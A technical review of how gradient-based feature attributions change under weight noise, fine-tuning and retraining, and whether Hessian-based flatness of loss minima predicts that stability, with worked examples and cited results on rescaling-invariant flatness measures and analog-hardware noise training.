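# Stability of feature attributions under weight perturbation, and its relation to the flatness of loss minima

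## Attributions, weight noise and flat minima

A feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it matters to one output of a model. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a map over the image. In a credit model, the features include income, age and savings. Developers use attributions to explain individual decisions, debug models and look for privacy or fairness problems. The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can change when the weights change even if the model's accuracy does not.

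Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how much feature attributions differ between networks trained from different random seeds. They trained 500 neural networks on German Credit, a small dataset of loan records, changing only the seed, which sets the weights training starts from. The networks had similar accuracy, but for the same applicant, two of them shared on average only 27% of their five most important features. One network's lists for two different applicants overlapped by 20%, so changing the seed altered the explanation almost as much as changing the person. Some features counted towards the prediction in one network and against it in another. The overlap between networks was 83% on the Adult income dataset and 12% on a seizure-detection dataset.

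Continuing to train a single network can also change its attribution map. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the maps of three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, on 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. They kept the pixels that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then divided the area covered by both maps by the area covered by either. The ratio ranged from 0.38 to 0.78 and depended on the attribution method as well as the network. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the steadiest of the three (0.78), but with the related method Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was steadier than InceptionV3 (0.69 against 0.64). Fine-tuning was more than a tiny update, and it made the networks better classifiers, so some of the change in the maps probably reflects what they learned.

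### Attribution methods

Write the model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a single number, usually the score for one class. An attribution is then a list of $d$ numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. The simplest choice is the plain gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ moves a little and the other features stay put. Some authors take its absolute value. The plain gradient has a known weakness: a feature can matter a lot and still get a score near zero, if $f$ happens to be level at that input. Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the value of the feature:

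$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, needs a reference input $x'$, known as the baseline (for images, often an all-black picture). It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

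The scores then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

The formulas measure different quantities, so their attributions can differ without any being in error. An example is the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, used throughout Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. At $x = (2, 3)$, the output is 6 and the plain gradient is $(3, 2)$. Gradient × input gives $(6, 6)$, which adds up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients gives $(3, 3)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$, but $(0, 6)$ from the baseline $(2, 0)$, because only the second feature then differs from the baseline.

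SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and gives each one the average change in the output when it joins, over all possible orders of joining. The user has to decide what value an absent feature takes. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, so most versions approximate it.

The first three methods all use the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$. When the weights change, that derivative changes, and the attribution changes with it.

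### Weights, loss and minima

A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear functions. Its weights, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds in these layers, and a large network has millions or more. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. Training repeatedly computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

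The loss is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. A minimum is a point lower than its surroundings, where all the first derivatives are zero. Modern networks often have a continuum of minima, as *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) notes, and these minima can differ in quality even when their training loss is the same.

One way they differ is in how steeply the ground rises around them. With a single weight, and a minimum at $\theta^*$, a small step $\delta$ gives

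$$L(\theta^* + \delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} h \, \delta^2$$

where $h$ is the second derivative of the loss. The first-derivative term has vanished because the slope at a minimum is zero. If $h = 2$, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. If $h = 200$, the same step raises it by 1. With many weights, the weight Hessian $H$ takes the place of $h$. It is the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights, and the rise becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal, determines the average rise over random directions.

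A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes a network at a flat minimum as one that keeps nearly the same training accuracy after small changes to its weights. It also notes that what counts as small depends on the size of the weights, since a change of size 1 can wreck a network whose weights are around 0.1 but hardly affect one whose weights are around 100. Researchers therefore use both additive noise, which has the same scale for every weight, and multiplicative noise, which multiplies each weight by a random factor near 1 and so moves large weights further than small ones.

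### Input robustness, weight stability and faithfulness

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, observe that "robustness" and "stability" are used inconsistently in the literature. They reserve "robustness" for when the model is fixed and "stability" for when it changes. This distinction is worth keeping because results about one are often read as results about the other.

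Input robustness means that a fixed network's attributions change little when the input is altered slightly. For example, we would hope that two photographs that look identical get similar attribution maps. Weight stability is the same property when the network is altered instead of the input. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a loan applicant is told that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal. The applicant finds better-paid work, but the bank has meanwhile updated its model. Credit score now counts for more than income, so the explanation that was correct for the old model is out of date.

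Changes to a network range from a little random noise, to fine-tuning on new data, to complete retraining. In one experiment, Meyer and colleagues compared the last two, using small networks that predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. Fine-tuning on updated data moved the weights by 1.53 and the input gradients by 0.122 on average. Retraining moved the weights more than twice as far, by 3.50, but the gradients by only 0.150, which is within the reported spread of the fine-tuning figure. The retrained networks started from the same initial weights as the originals, so the comparison does not include the effect of a new seed.

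This difference in size matters for flatness because the weight Hessian describes the loss landscape close to one minimum. It gives some information about the effects of noise and small updates. A network trained from another seed will usually finish at another minimum, possibly far away, and the curvature at the old one doesn't directly limit how much the new network's attributions will differ. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a reliability index that scores input noise separately from model changes, but the model-change score covers both successive checkpoints (saved states from one training run) and new seeds, so a good score could come from either.

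Attributions may differ even more between models of different kinds. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets and found that attributions agreed strongly within a class of models, such as tree-based models, and less across classes. Attributions can still disagree within a class, as they did in Black and colleagues' German Credit results, which came from neural networks alone.

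Faithfulness is separate from stability. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what a particular network uses to produce its output for a particular input. Researchers commonly test this by altering the high-scoring features and measuring how the output changes. A method that drew the outlines of objects regardless of the network would be perfectly stable under weight changes but would reveal nothing about the network. A faithful attribution, however, has to change if an update leads the network to rely on different features.

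Black and colleagues proved that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and have unrelated gradients. Take a classifier that outputs "yes" when its score is positive and "no" when it is negative, and any other bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function $g$, whatever its gradients. In each "yes" region, add a constant to $g$ large enough to make it positive; in each "no" region, subtract one large enough to make it negative. The new classifier gives the same labels as the first. Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so the new classifier's gradients are those of $g$, except in a thin strip along the boundary between labels. The two classifiers' gradient attributions can therefore be unrelated even though each is correct for its own network. The theorem concerns labels and does not show that ordinary training produces such extreme pairs, though the German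 Credit figures suggest that it can produce less extreme ones.

Sengupta and colleagues therefore offer their index as a complement to tests of faithfulness. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) also score robustness and faithfulness separately in their paper on *NoiseGrad*, a method that averages attributions over noisy copies of a network's weights.

Attributions can also differ between explanation methods when the weights haven't changed. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to the same models and found that the methods often disagreed. A test of weight stability therefore needs to use the same method before and after the perturbation, and Elangovan and Ting's reversed rankings are a good reason to repeat the test with more than one method.

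### Comparing two maps

Suppose a network gives four features the scores $a = (4, 3, 2, 1)$ and, after an update, $b = (3, 4, 1, 2)$. Whether this is a small change depends on the measure. The last column of the table compares $a$ with $10a = (40, 30, 20, 10)$, which has the same proportions.

| Measure | What it compares | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $10a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Direction of the two lists of scores | 0.93 | 1 |
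| Spearman rank correlation | Order of the features | 0.60 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | The single highest-scoring feature | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | The two highest-scoring features, in any order | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | Total size of the difference | 2.0 | 49.3 |

Top-k overlap usually ranks features by magnitude, so a score of −0.4 ranks above one of 0.3. Another measure for images is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

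How stable attributions appear can depend on the measure. Meyer and colleagues retrained networks on slightly noisy loan data and compared plain gradients before and after. On average, 55% of an applicant's top five features stayed in the top five with the same sign, but all five did so for only about 1% of applicants.

A measure also needs a baseline, because a score is hard to interpret on its own. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, Black and colleagues found an average structural similarity of 0.25 between maps for the same picture from networks with different seeds. Maps for different pictures from one network scored 0.50, so by this measure the maps differed more between seeds than between pictures.

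Many studies normalize a map before comparing it, for instance by dividing its scores by the map's overall length. This discards the map's size, so $a$ and $10a$ become identical. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, do this on purpose because they consider a change of direction closer to a change of meaning, and because people typically normalize maps before displaying them. After normalization, the distance between two maps at an angle $\alpha$ is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, which is about 0.37 for $a$ and $b$.

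When gradients are very small, normalization can make a small change look large. If a map changes from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(0, 0.01)$, the Euclidean distance is only 0.014, but the cosine similarity is zero and the displayed picture is completely different. A proof that a weight change moves the gradient only slightly therefore doesn't guarantee that a viewer will see a similar map.

### The hypothesis

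The hypothesis is that networks at flat minima give steadier and more faithful attributions. The argument for steadiness is that the loss at a flat minimum hardly rises when the weights change slightly, which suggests that the network still computes much the same function. If so, its gradients with respect to the input should also be much the same.

The last step is the weak one, because the loss depends on the network's outputs at the training examples, whereas a gradient attribution depends on how those outputs change as the input moves away from those examples. The argument needs a further link between the loss's curvature with respect to the weights and the network's behaviour around the input.

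Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that flatter regions of weight space give more robust gradient attributions, but their main experiments alter the input, so they test robustness to input changes rather than weight changes. Results on predictions rather than attributions are also a reason for caution. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) prove that flatness gives local but not global robustness to adversarial changes to the input. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports cases in which sharper minima coincide with more reliable models.

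The claim about faithfulness needs a separate argument. A flat minimum might well keep an attribution map stable when the weights change, but a stable map can still misrepresent the network both before and after the change.

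## How flatness is measured and why rescaling weights changes it

To test whether flat minima give steadier attributions, researchers usually measure flatness by the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Both depend on the scale of the weights, and in many networks the weights can be rescaled without changing the function.

### The trace and random noise

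Suppose each weight receives an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $\varepsilon$ for the list of errors and $g_i$ for the first derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$. For small errors,

$$L(\theta + \varepsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \sum_i g_i \varepsilon_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\, \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j$$

Now average over many draws of the noise. Each $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero, so the slope term disappears. The product $\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j$ averages to zero when $i$ and $j$ are different weights, because their errors are independent, and to $\sigma^2$ when they are the same weight. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

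$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \varepsilon)\big] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i H_{ii} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The formula doesn't require the slopes to be zero, as they are at an exact minimum. This is useful because training usually stops a little short of one.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, compared the formula with the measured rise in loss on several fine-tuned networks, averaging over 100 draws of noise. The two agreed to within 3%. They used different ranges of noise for different architectures because the weights had different scales. A single draw gives a much worse estimate because the slope term cancels only on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore add each noise vector to the original weights, separately subtract it from them, and average the two results. This cancels the slope terms exactly and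 leaves the curvature term, which is the same for both signs.

### Average and worst-case sharpness

Random noise spreads over all directions, whereas the most damaging step of a given length $\rho$ from a minimum follows the direction of greatest curvature. That step raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Which of two minima is flatter can depend on whether flatness is measured by the average or the worst-case increase in loss. Suppose the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 at minimum A and a thousand eigenvalues of 1 at minimum B, with all others zero. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ raises the loss on average by 0.5 at A and by 5 at B. The worst step of length 0.1 raises it by 0.5 at A and by only 0.005 at B. A is therefore ten times flatter by the trace, but B is a hundred times flatter by the largest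 eigenvalue. A claim that one network has a flatter minimum than another is incomplete without the measure used.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that reappears throughout the literature on flatness, starts from the worst case. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

Searching exactly for the worst $\varepsilon$ at every training step would take too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ uphill along the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that this shortcut affects the result: for small steps, SAM lowers the Hessian's largest eigenvalue when it uses the whole dataset at once, but lowers the Hessian's trace when it uses one example at a time.

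### The rescaling objection

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this property to argue against most definitions of flatness. If one layer's weights in a ReLU network are multiplied by $\alpha$ and the next layer's are divided by $\alpha$, the two factors cancel and the network's output stays the same for every input. The input gradients also stay the same, as does every attribution that depends only on the function the network computes.

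Rescaling changes the curvature because a step of fixed size is smaller relative to the enlarged layer and larger relative to the shrunken one. Second derivatives within the enlarged layer fall by a factor of $\alpha^2$, and those within the shrunken layer rise by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, a suitable $\alpha$ makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. When no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is at least as large as that eigenvalue, so it grows as well.

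A network with two weights is enough to see this. Let $f(x) = v \cdot w \cdot x$, with one training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$. The network has no ReLU, but the factors cancel in the same way. Every pair of weights with $vw = 1$ fits the example perfectly, and at such a pair the Hessian, with $v$ listed first, is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w^2 & 1 \\ 1 & v^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

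The Hessian's trace is $v^2 + w^2$. One eigenvalue is zero because $v$ and $w$ can change in one direction without altering their product to first order, so the other eigenvalue equals the trace. The trace is 2 at $v = w = 1$ and 100.01 at $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$. Both networks compute $f(x) = x$, with an input gradient of 1 everywhere.

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives the first network an expected loss of about 0.010 and the second about 0.50. The exact value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(v^2 + w^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^4$, so the trace formula underestimates it by 0.00005 for both networks. Nearly all of the second network's expected loss comes from the noise in $w$, which $v$ multiplies by ten.

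The objection holds for the faithfulness and input robustness of attributions, which are identical in the two copies and so cannot be determined from the raw trace. It has less force for weight stability, because the second copy is more fragile under additive noise of a fixed size. For such noise, the raw trace is a sensible measure of how much the loss is likely to rise. That rise still depends on both the weights and the noise, so rescaling the layers before adding the noise changes the result.

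Definitions of flatness that don't use the Hessian also have problems. One measures the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima count as equally flat. Another definition measures the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can make a minimum look sharp under this definition by shrinking one layer until all its weights fit within that distance. A step of that size can then set the layer to zero, leaving a network whose output no longer depends on its input.

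Ordinary training does not necessarily produce badly unbalanced networks. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - w^2$ constant, so training that starts with equal positive weights ends at $v = w = 1$. A flatness comparison is more likely to mislead when the networks differ in architecture, starting weights or training method, because their layers may have ended up at different scales.

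### Measures that survive rescaling

The simplest repair is to use multiplicative noise. If each weight becomes $\theta_i(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_i)$, with $\varepsilon_i$ now a standard Gaussian, the error in weight $i$ has variance $\sigma^2\theta_i^2$ and the expected rise in loss is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i \theta_i^2 H_{ii}$$

Rescaling a layer by $\alpha$ multiplies each $\theta_i^2$ in it by $\alpha^2$ and divides the matching $H_{ii}$ by $\alpha^2$, so the sum $\sum_i \theta_i^2 H_{ii}$ stays the same. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the expected loss is 0.01005 for both two-weight networks.

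One can also compare networks after rescaling each to its flattest form. For a network with $D$ layers, *Minimum sharpness* (2021) gives the resulting trace as $D$ times the geometric mean of the layers' traces. In the two-weight example, this is $2\sqrt{w^2 v^2} = 2$ for every rescaled copy, which is the trace at $v = w = 1$.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived their measure from a connection between features and weights. They write the network as $g(\mathbf{w}\,\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute, $\mathbf{w}$ is the weight matrix of one chosen layer, and $g$ is everything after it. For any matrix $A$,

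$$g\big(\mathbf{w}(\phi(x) + A\phi(x))\big) = g\big((\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{w}A)\,\phi(x)\big)$$

Changing the features by $A\phi(x)$ therefore has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by $\mathbf{w}A$. The change in the weights is proportional to the weights themselves, which is why rescaling does no harm. Relative flatness is

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle \mathbf{w}_s, \mathbf{w}_{s'} \rangle \, \mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

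where $\mathbf{w}_s$ is row $s$ of the matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives for the weights in rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a larger $\kappa$ means a sharper minimum. If there are $m$ features, and random rotations or reflections of size $\delta$ perturb them while the labels stay fixed, the loss rises on average by about $\delta^2\kappa/(2m)$. For the weight $w$ in the small example, $\kappa = w^2 v^2 = 1$ at both minima.

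Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image network, to 110 different minima on the CIFAR-10 image dataset by varying the starting weights, learning rate, batch size and optimizer. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap (the difference between the loss on new data and on training data) than did the ordinary trace or the three other measures they tried. One of those three, the Fisher–Rao norm, had the weakest correlation even though it is also unaffected by rescaling, so invariance to rescaling is not enough to make a measure useful. The theory requires nearby points in feature space to have the same label, and on synthetic data the correlation disappeared when they did not. All of this evidence concerns generalization, and each value of $\kappa$ covers a single layer.

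In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) removes the redundancy before measuring curvature. A symmetry here is a change of weights, such as rescaling, that leaves the function unchanged. Treating all weight settings related by symmetries as a single point gives a new space, the quotient manifold. Symmetry-quotient flatness is the trace of the loss's Hessian on this space, computed with a fixed metric (a rule for measuring distance) at a solution that fits the training data exactly. Larger values again mean sharper minima.

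In the two-weight example, each point of the quotient space is a value of the product $p = vw$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(p - 1)^2$. With ordinary distance in $p$, the loss has second derivative 1. The networks at $v = w = 1$ and at $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$ are the same point in this space, so they have the same flatness. For squared loss, Miyagawa proved that the measure equals the squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient space, averaged over the training examples. In this example, that gradient is also 1.

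The flatness still depends on the choice of metric. If every distance in $p$ were doubled, the flatness would be 1/4 instead of 1. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bases the metric on the network's outputs for the training sample, so that distance reflects changes in what the network computes. In the example, this metric again gives ordinary distance in $p$.

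The evidence for the quotient measure is thin so far. Miyagawa tested the theory on two-layer networks with at most 40 hidden units and 25 training points. In one run, the network became sharper by this measure as the training loss fell. The exact identity with gradients does not hold for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, and fully accounting for swaps of hidden units needs further theory.

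### Training for large weight noise

The trace formula holds for small noise, but some hardware produces large errors. Analog chips store weights as conductances, which vary from device to device and drift over time. In 2026, several groups tested how much accuracy a network can keep under such errors.

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100. They scaled the noise in each filter to that filter's largest weight, so that rescaling the weights would not reduce the noise's effect. They compared ordinary training with SAM and with training that adds random noise at every step, and averaged the results over three trained networks and ten draws of test noise. The table gives the test accuracy for each method at its best setting. In the "rising" rows, the perturbation starts at zero and grows during training.

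| Training method | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| SAM, constant | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| Random noise, constant | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, rising | 79.5% | 77.6% | 68.1% | 60.2% |
| Random noise, rising | 78.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% |

Without noise, the ordinary network scored 79.3%. Training with SAM worked best when the noise was small, and training with random noise worked best when it was large. Jacobson and colleagues attribute SAM's difficulty to very small gradients at the perturbed weights, which stall training early on. This would explain why a gradual increase helps. They also used noisy test accuracy to decide when to stop each run, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

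Accuracy under noise was highest when the training noise was stronger than the test noise. At a test strength of 0.07, training with constant noise of 0.07 gave 59.4% accuracy, and training with 0.08 gave 61.4%. However, noiseless accuracy dropped to about 77%. A theoretical bound by Jacobson and colleagues may explain why stronger training noise helped. More training noise raises the noisy training loss but shrinks the bound's allowance for error on new data.

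Their results on another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, show that flatness on training data can differ from flatness on new data. Under test noise of 0.05, a network trained with noise of 0.02 classified 72.9% of the training pictures correctly, compared with 68.5% for one trained with noise of 0.08. On new pictures, the first network classified 43.7% correctly and the second 54.3%. A Hessian computed on the training set can therefore be a poor guide to how a network will respond to weight noise on new inputs, which are usually the ones people want explained.

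Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used multiplicative noise in *ABNAT*. They simulated a chip that stores each weight as eight binary digits and multiplied every digit by its own random factor, $1 + \sigma\varepsilon$. With $\sigma = 0.20$, the accuracy of a small image Transformer on CIFAR-100 fell to 2.1%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Training with noise raised it to 58.9%, and also training the noisy network to match the output probabilities and attention maps of a clean copy raised it to 70.1%. (An attention map describes how strongly a Transformer draws on each part of its input at a given step.) Without noise, these two networks scored 69.6% and 79.3%, whereas the network trained with neither method scored 86.3% even at $\sigma = 0.05$, so protection against heavy noise substantially reduced accuracy in normal conditions.

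The results were worse for language models. At $\sigma = 0.20$, Yao and colleagues' best method cut the perplexity of Pythia-2.8B from 2,330 to 941. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so the repaired model was still close to useless. How a model generates text can also matter. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several rounds, withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise on analog chips as models that write one token after another. It attributes the advantage to diffusion models committing to tokens later.

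A network can keep giving the right answer but reach it in a different way. Yao and colleagues compared a clean network with two noise-trained networks on images that all three classified correctly at $\sigma = 0.20$. The network trained only to give correct answers under noise had an average confidence of 0.90, but its ten most-attended image patches had just an 18% overlap with the clean network's. The network trained with attention matching had an overlap of 36% and an average confidence of 0.68. Some of the difference from the clean network must come from the extra training, which changed the weights before the test noise was added. Attention maps also differ from the gradient attributions defined earlier.

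## How a change in the weights changes a gradient attribution

The weight Hessian measures flatness, but the change in a gradient attribution under weight noise depends on a different second derivative, that of the network's output with respect to an input feature and a weight. The two agree in the two-weight network but can differ in a model with a constant term.

### The mixed derivative

Write $g(x, \theta)$ for the input gradient, the list of derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. If the weights change by a small amount $\varepsilon$ while the input stays fixed,

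$$g(x, \theta + \varepsilon) \approx g(x, \theta) + M\varepsilon, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \, \partial \theta_j}$$

The matrix $M$ is the mixed derivative. It has a row for each input feature and a column for each weight, and $M_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score of feature $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes.

Now let each weight receive an independent Gaussian error with variance $\sigma^2$. As in the trace formula, products of errors in different weights average to zero, which leaves

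$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x, \theta + \varepsilon) - g(x, \theta)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2$$

The sum is the squared norm of $M$. Multiplicative noise multiplies each term by $\theta_j^2$, so the result no longer depends on how the layers are scaled. The formula also covers the other gradient methods. Gradient × input multiplies row $i$ of $M$ by $x_i$. Integrated Gradients replaces $M$ with its average along the path from the baseline and multiplies row $i$ by $x_i - x'_i$.

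The weight Hessian does not contain the mixed derivative $M$. For squared loss and a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the gradient $\partial f / \partial \theta$ at the training inputs. $M$ is the rate at which this gradient changes as the input moves, which its length at the training inputs does not determine.

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, derived the full covariance of the attribution under such noise, $\sigma^2 M M^\top$, and compared it with the spread they measured over random draws. The formula matched the measurements for all five attribution methods they tried, with $\sigma$ from 0.000001 to 0.5, on a small classifier of handwritten digits and a small network that predicts the fuel economy of cars. However, they perturbed only the final layer's weights. A network's score (before any conversion to a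 probability) and its input gradient are both linear in those weights, so the first-order formula is exact for plain gradients, and noise in the earlier layers would be a harder test.

ReLU units are one reason to expect the mixed-derivative formula to fail. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b)$ at $x = 1$ with $b = 0.99$. Raising $b$ by 0.02 lowers the output only from 0.01 to 0, but it lowers the gradient from 1 to 0. The mixed derivative is zero on both sides of this jump, so the formula predicts no change in the gradient. Chiaburu and colleagues found a related failure when they added noise to the inputs instead of the weights. On the digit data, gradient attributions varied just as much however small the noise was, and this stopped when they removed the ReLU.

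### The two-weight network again

In the network $f(x) = v \cdot w \cdot x$, the attribution is the product $vw$. Its derivatives with respect to $v$ and $w$ are $w$ and $v$, so the squared norm of the mixed derivative is $v^2 + w^2$, which equals the trace of the Hessian.

The attribution is 1 at both minima. Under additive noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, its standard deviation is 0.14 at $v = w = 1$ and 1.0 at $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$. In the unbalanced network, $w$ equals the standard deviation of the noise, so the attribution has the wrong sign in about 16% of draws, which practically never happens in the balanced network. Under multiplicative noise, the standard deviation of the attribution is 0.14 for both networks.

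Flatness and stability agree here because the model is linear in $x$ and passes through the origin. Its slope $vw$ is both the gradient attribution and the output at the training input $x = 1$. The loss is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(vw - 1)^2$, and any change in the attribution from 1 raises the loss. The expected losses given earlier for the two networks, 0.010 and 0.50, are half the variances of their attributions.

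### A flat direction that changes the attribution

Now take $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, again with one training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w + b - 1)^2$, and its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction $(1, -1)$, in which $w$ rises and $b$ falls by the same amount. The output at $x = 1$ stays the same, so the loss is constant at any distance in this direction. The attribution is $w$, so it changes by the same amount as the weight. Moving from $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ to $w = -1$ and $b = 2$ preserves the perfect fit, but increasing the feature now lowers the output instead of raising it.

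Sharpness can also change without affecting the attribution. Replacing $b$ with $100b$ in the model raises the trace of the Hessian from 2 to 10,001, but noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves the attribution by 0.1 in both versions.

More data narrows the gap only where the new inputs differ from the old ones. Suppose a second training example has $x = 1.1$ and $y = 1.1$. Moving the weights in the same direction until the attribution rises from 1 to 2 now raises the average loss, but only to 0.0025.

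The flatness hypothesis is weak at this step because the loss constrains a model's outputs at the training points but not its input gradients there. With squared loss, one output and a perfect fit to $n$ examples, the Hessian has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues. A network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples therefore has at least 950,000 directions in which the loss is flat to second order, and a step in any of them may change the input gradient. If flat minima give steadier attributions, the reason must be the architecture or which solution training reaches.

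### From shifted data to shifted attributions

Meyer and colleagues studied how much gradient attributions change when a developer updates a network on slightly different data. They bounded the distance the weights move from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, and then the change in the input gradient per unit of that distance.

The sensitivity of the gradient is the easier part. They define the gradient-parameter Lipschitz constant as the average size of the mixed derivative, over inputs $x$ and over the straight line between the two sets of weights:

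$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_x \, \|M(x, \theta)\|_2$$

Here the norm is the greatest factor by which $M$ can stretch a step in the weights. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_x \, \|g(x, \theta_2) - g(x, \theta_1)\| \le \mathcal{L} \, \|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|$$

Because $\mathcal{L}$ averages over the whole line, the inequality holds for both large and small steps, provided the gradient varies smoothly along it. However, the inequality gives only an upper bound on the change. Between the balanced and unbalanced two-weight networks, this bound is about 50, while the actual change is zero.

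For the weights, they proved that

$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L_x \, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

The distance $d$ is the average gap between the inputs of the two datasets when they are paired as closely as possible. $L_x$ is an upper limit on how fast the first network's loss can change as an input moves. The constant $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ that training adds to the loss to keep the weights small.

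Meyer and colleagues prove the bound as follows. Moving the inputs by an average of $d$ raises the old network's loss by at most $L_x d$. The new weights are at a minimum of the loss on the new data, and weight decay adds $2\gamma$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the loss grows by at least $\gamma$ times the squared distance from the new weights. If the old weights were far from the new ones, their loss on the new data would exceed the limit from the first step. The constant $C$, which they expect to be small, covers any difference between the lowest losses on the two datasets.

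The proof assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and that training reaches a unique minimum for each dataset. Because of the second assumption, the proof does not cover weight changes caused by a different random seed. The distance compares only the inputs, so it does not reflect changes in the labels.

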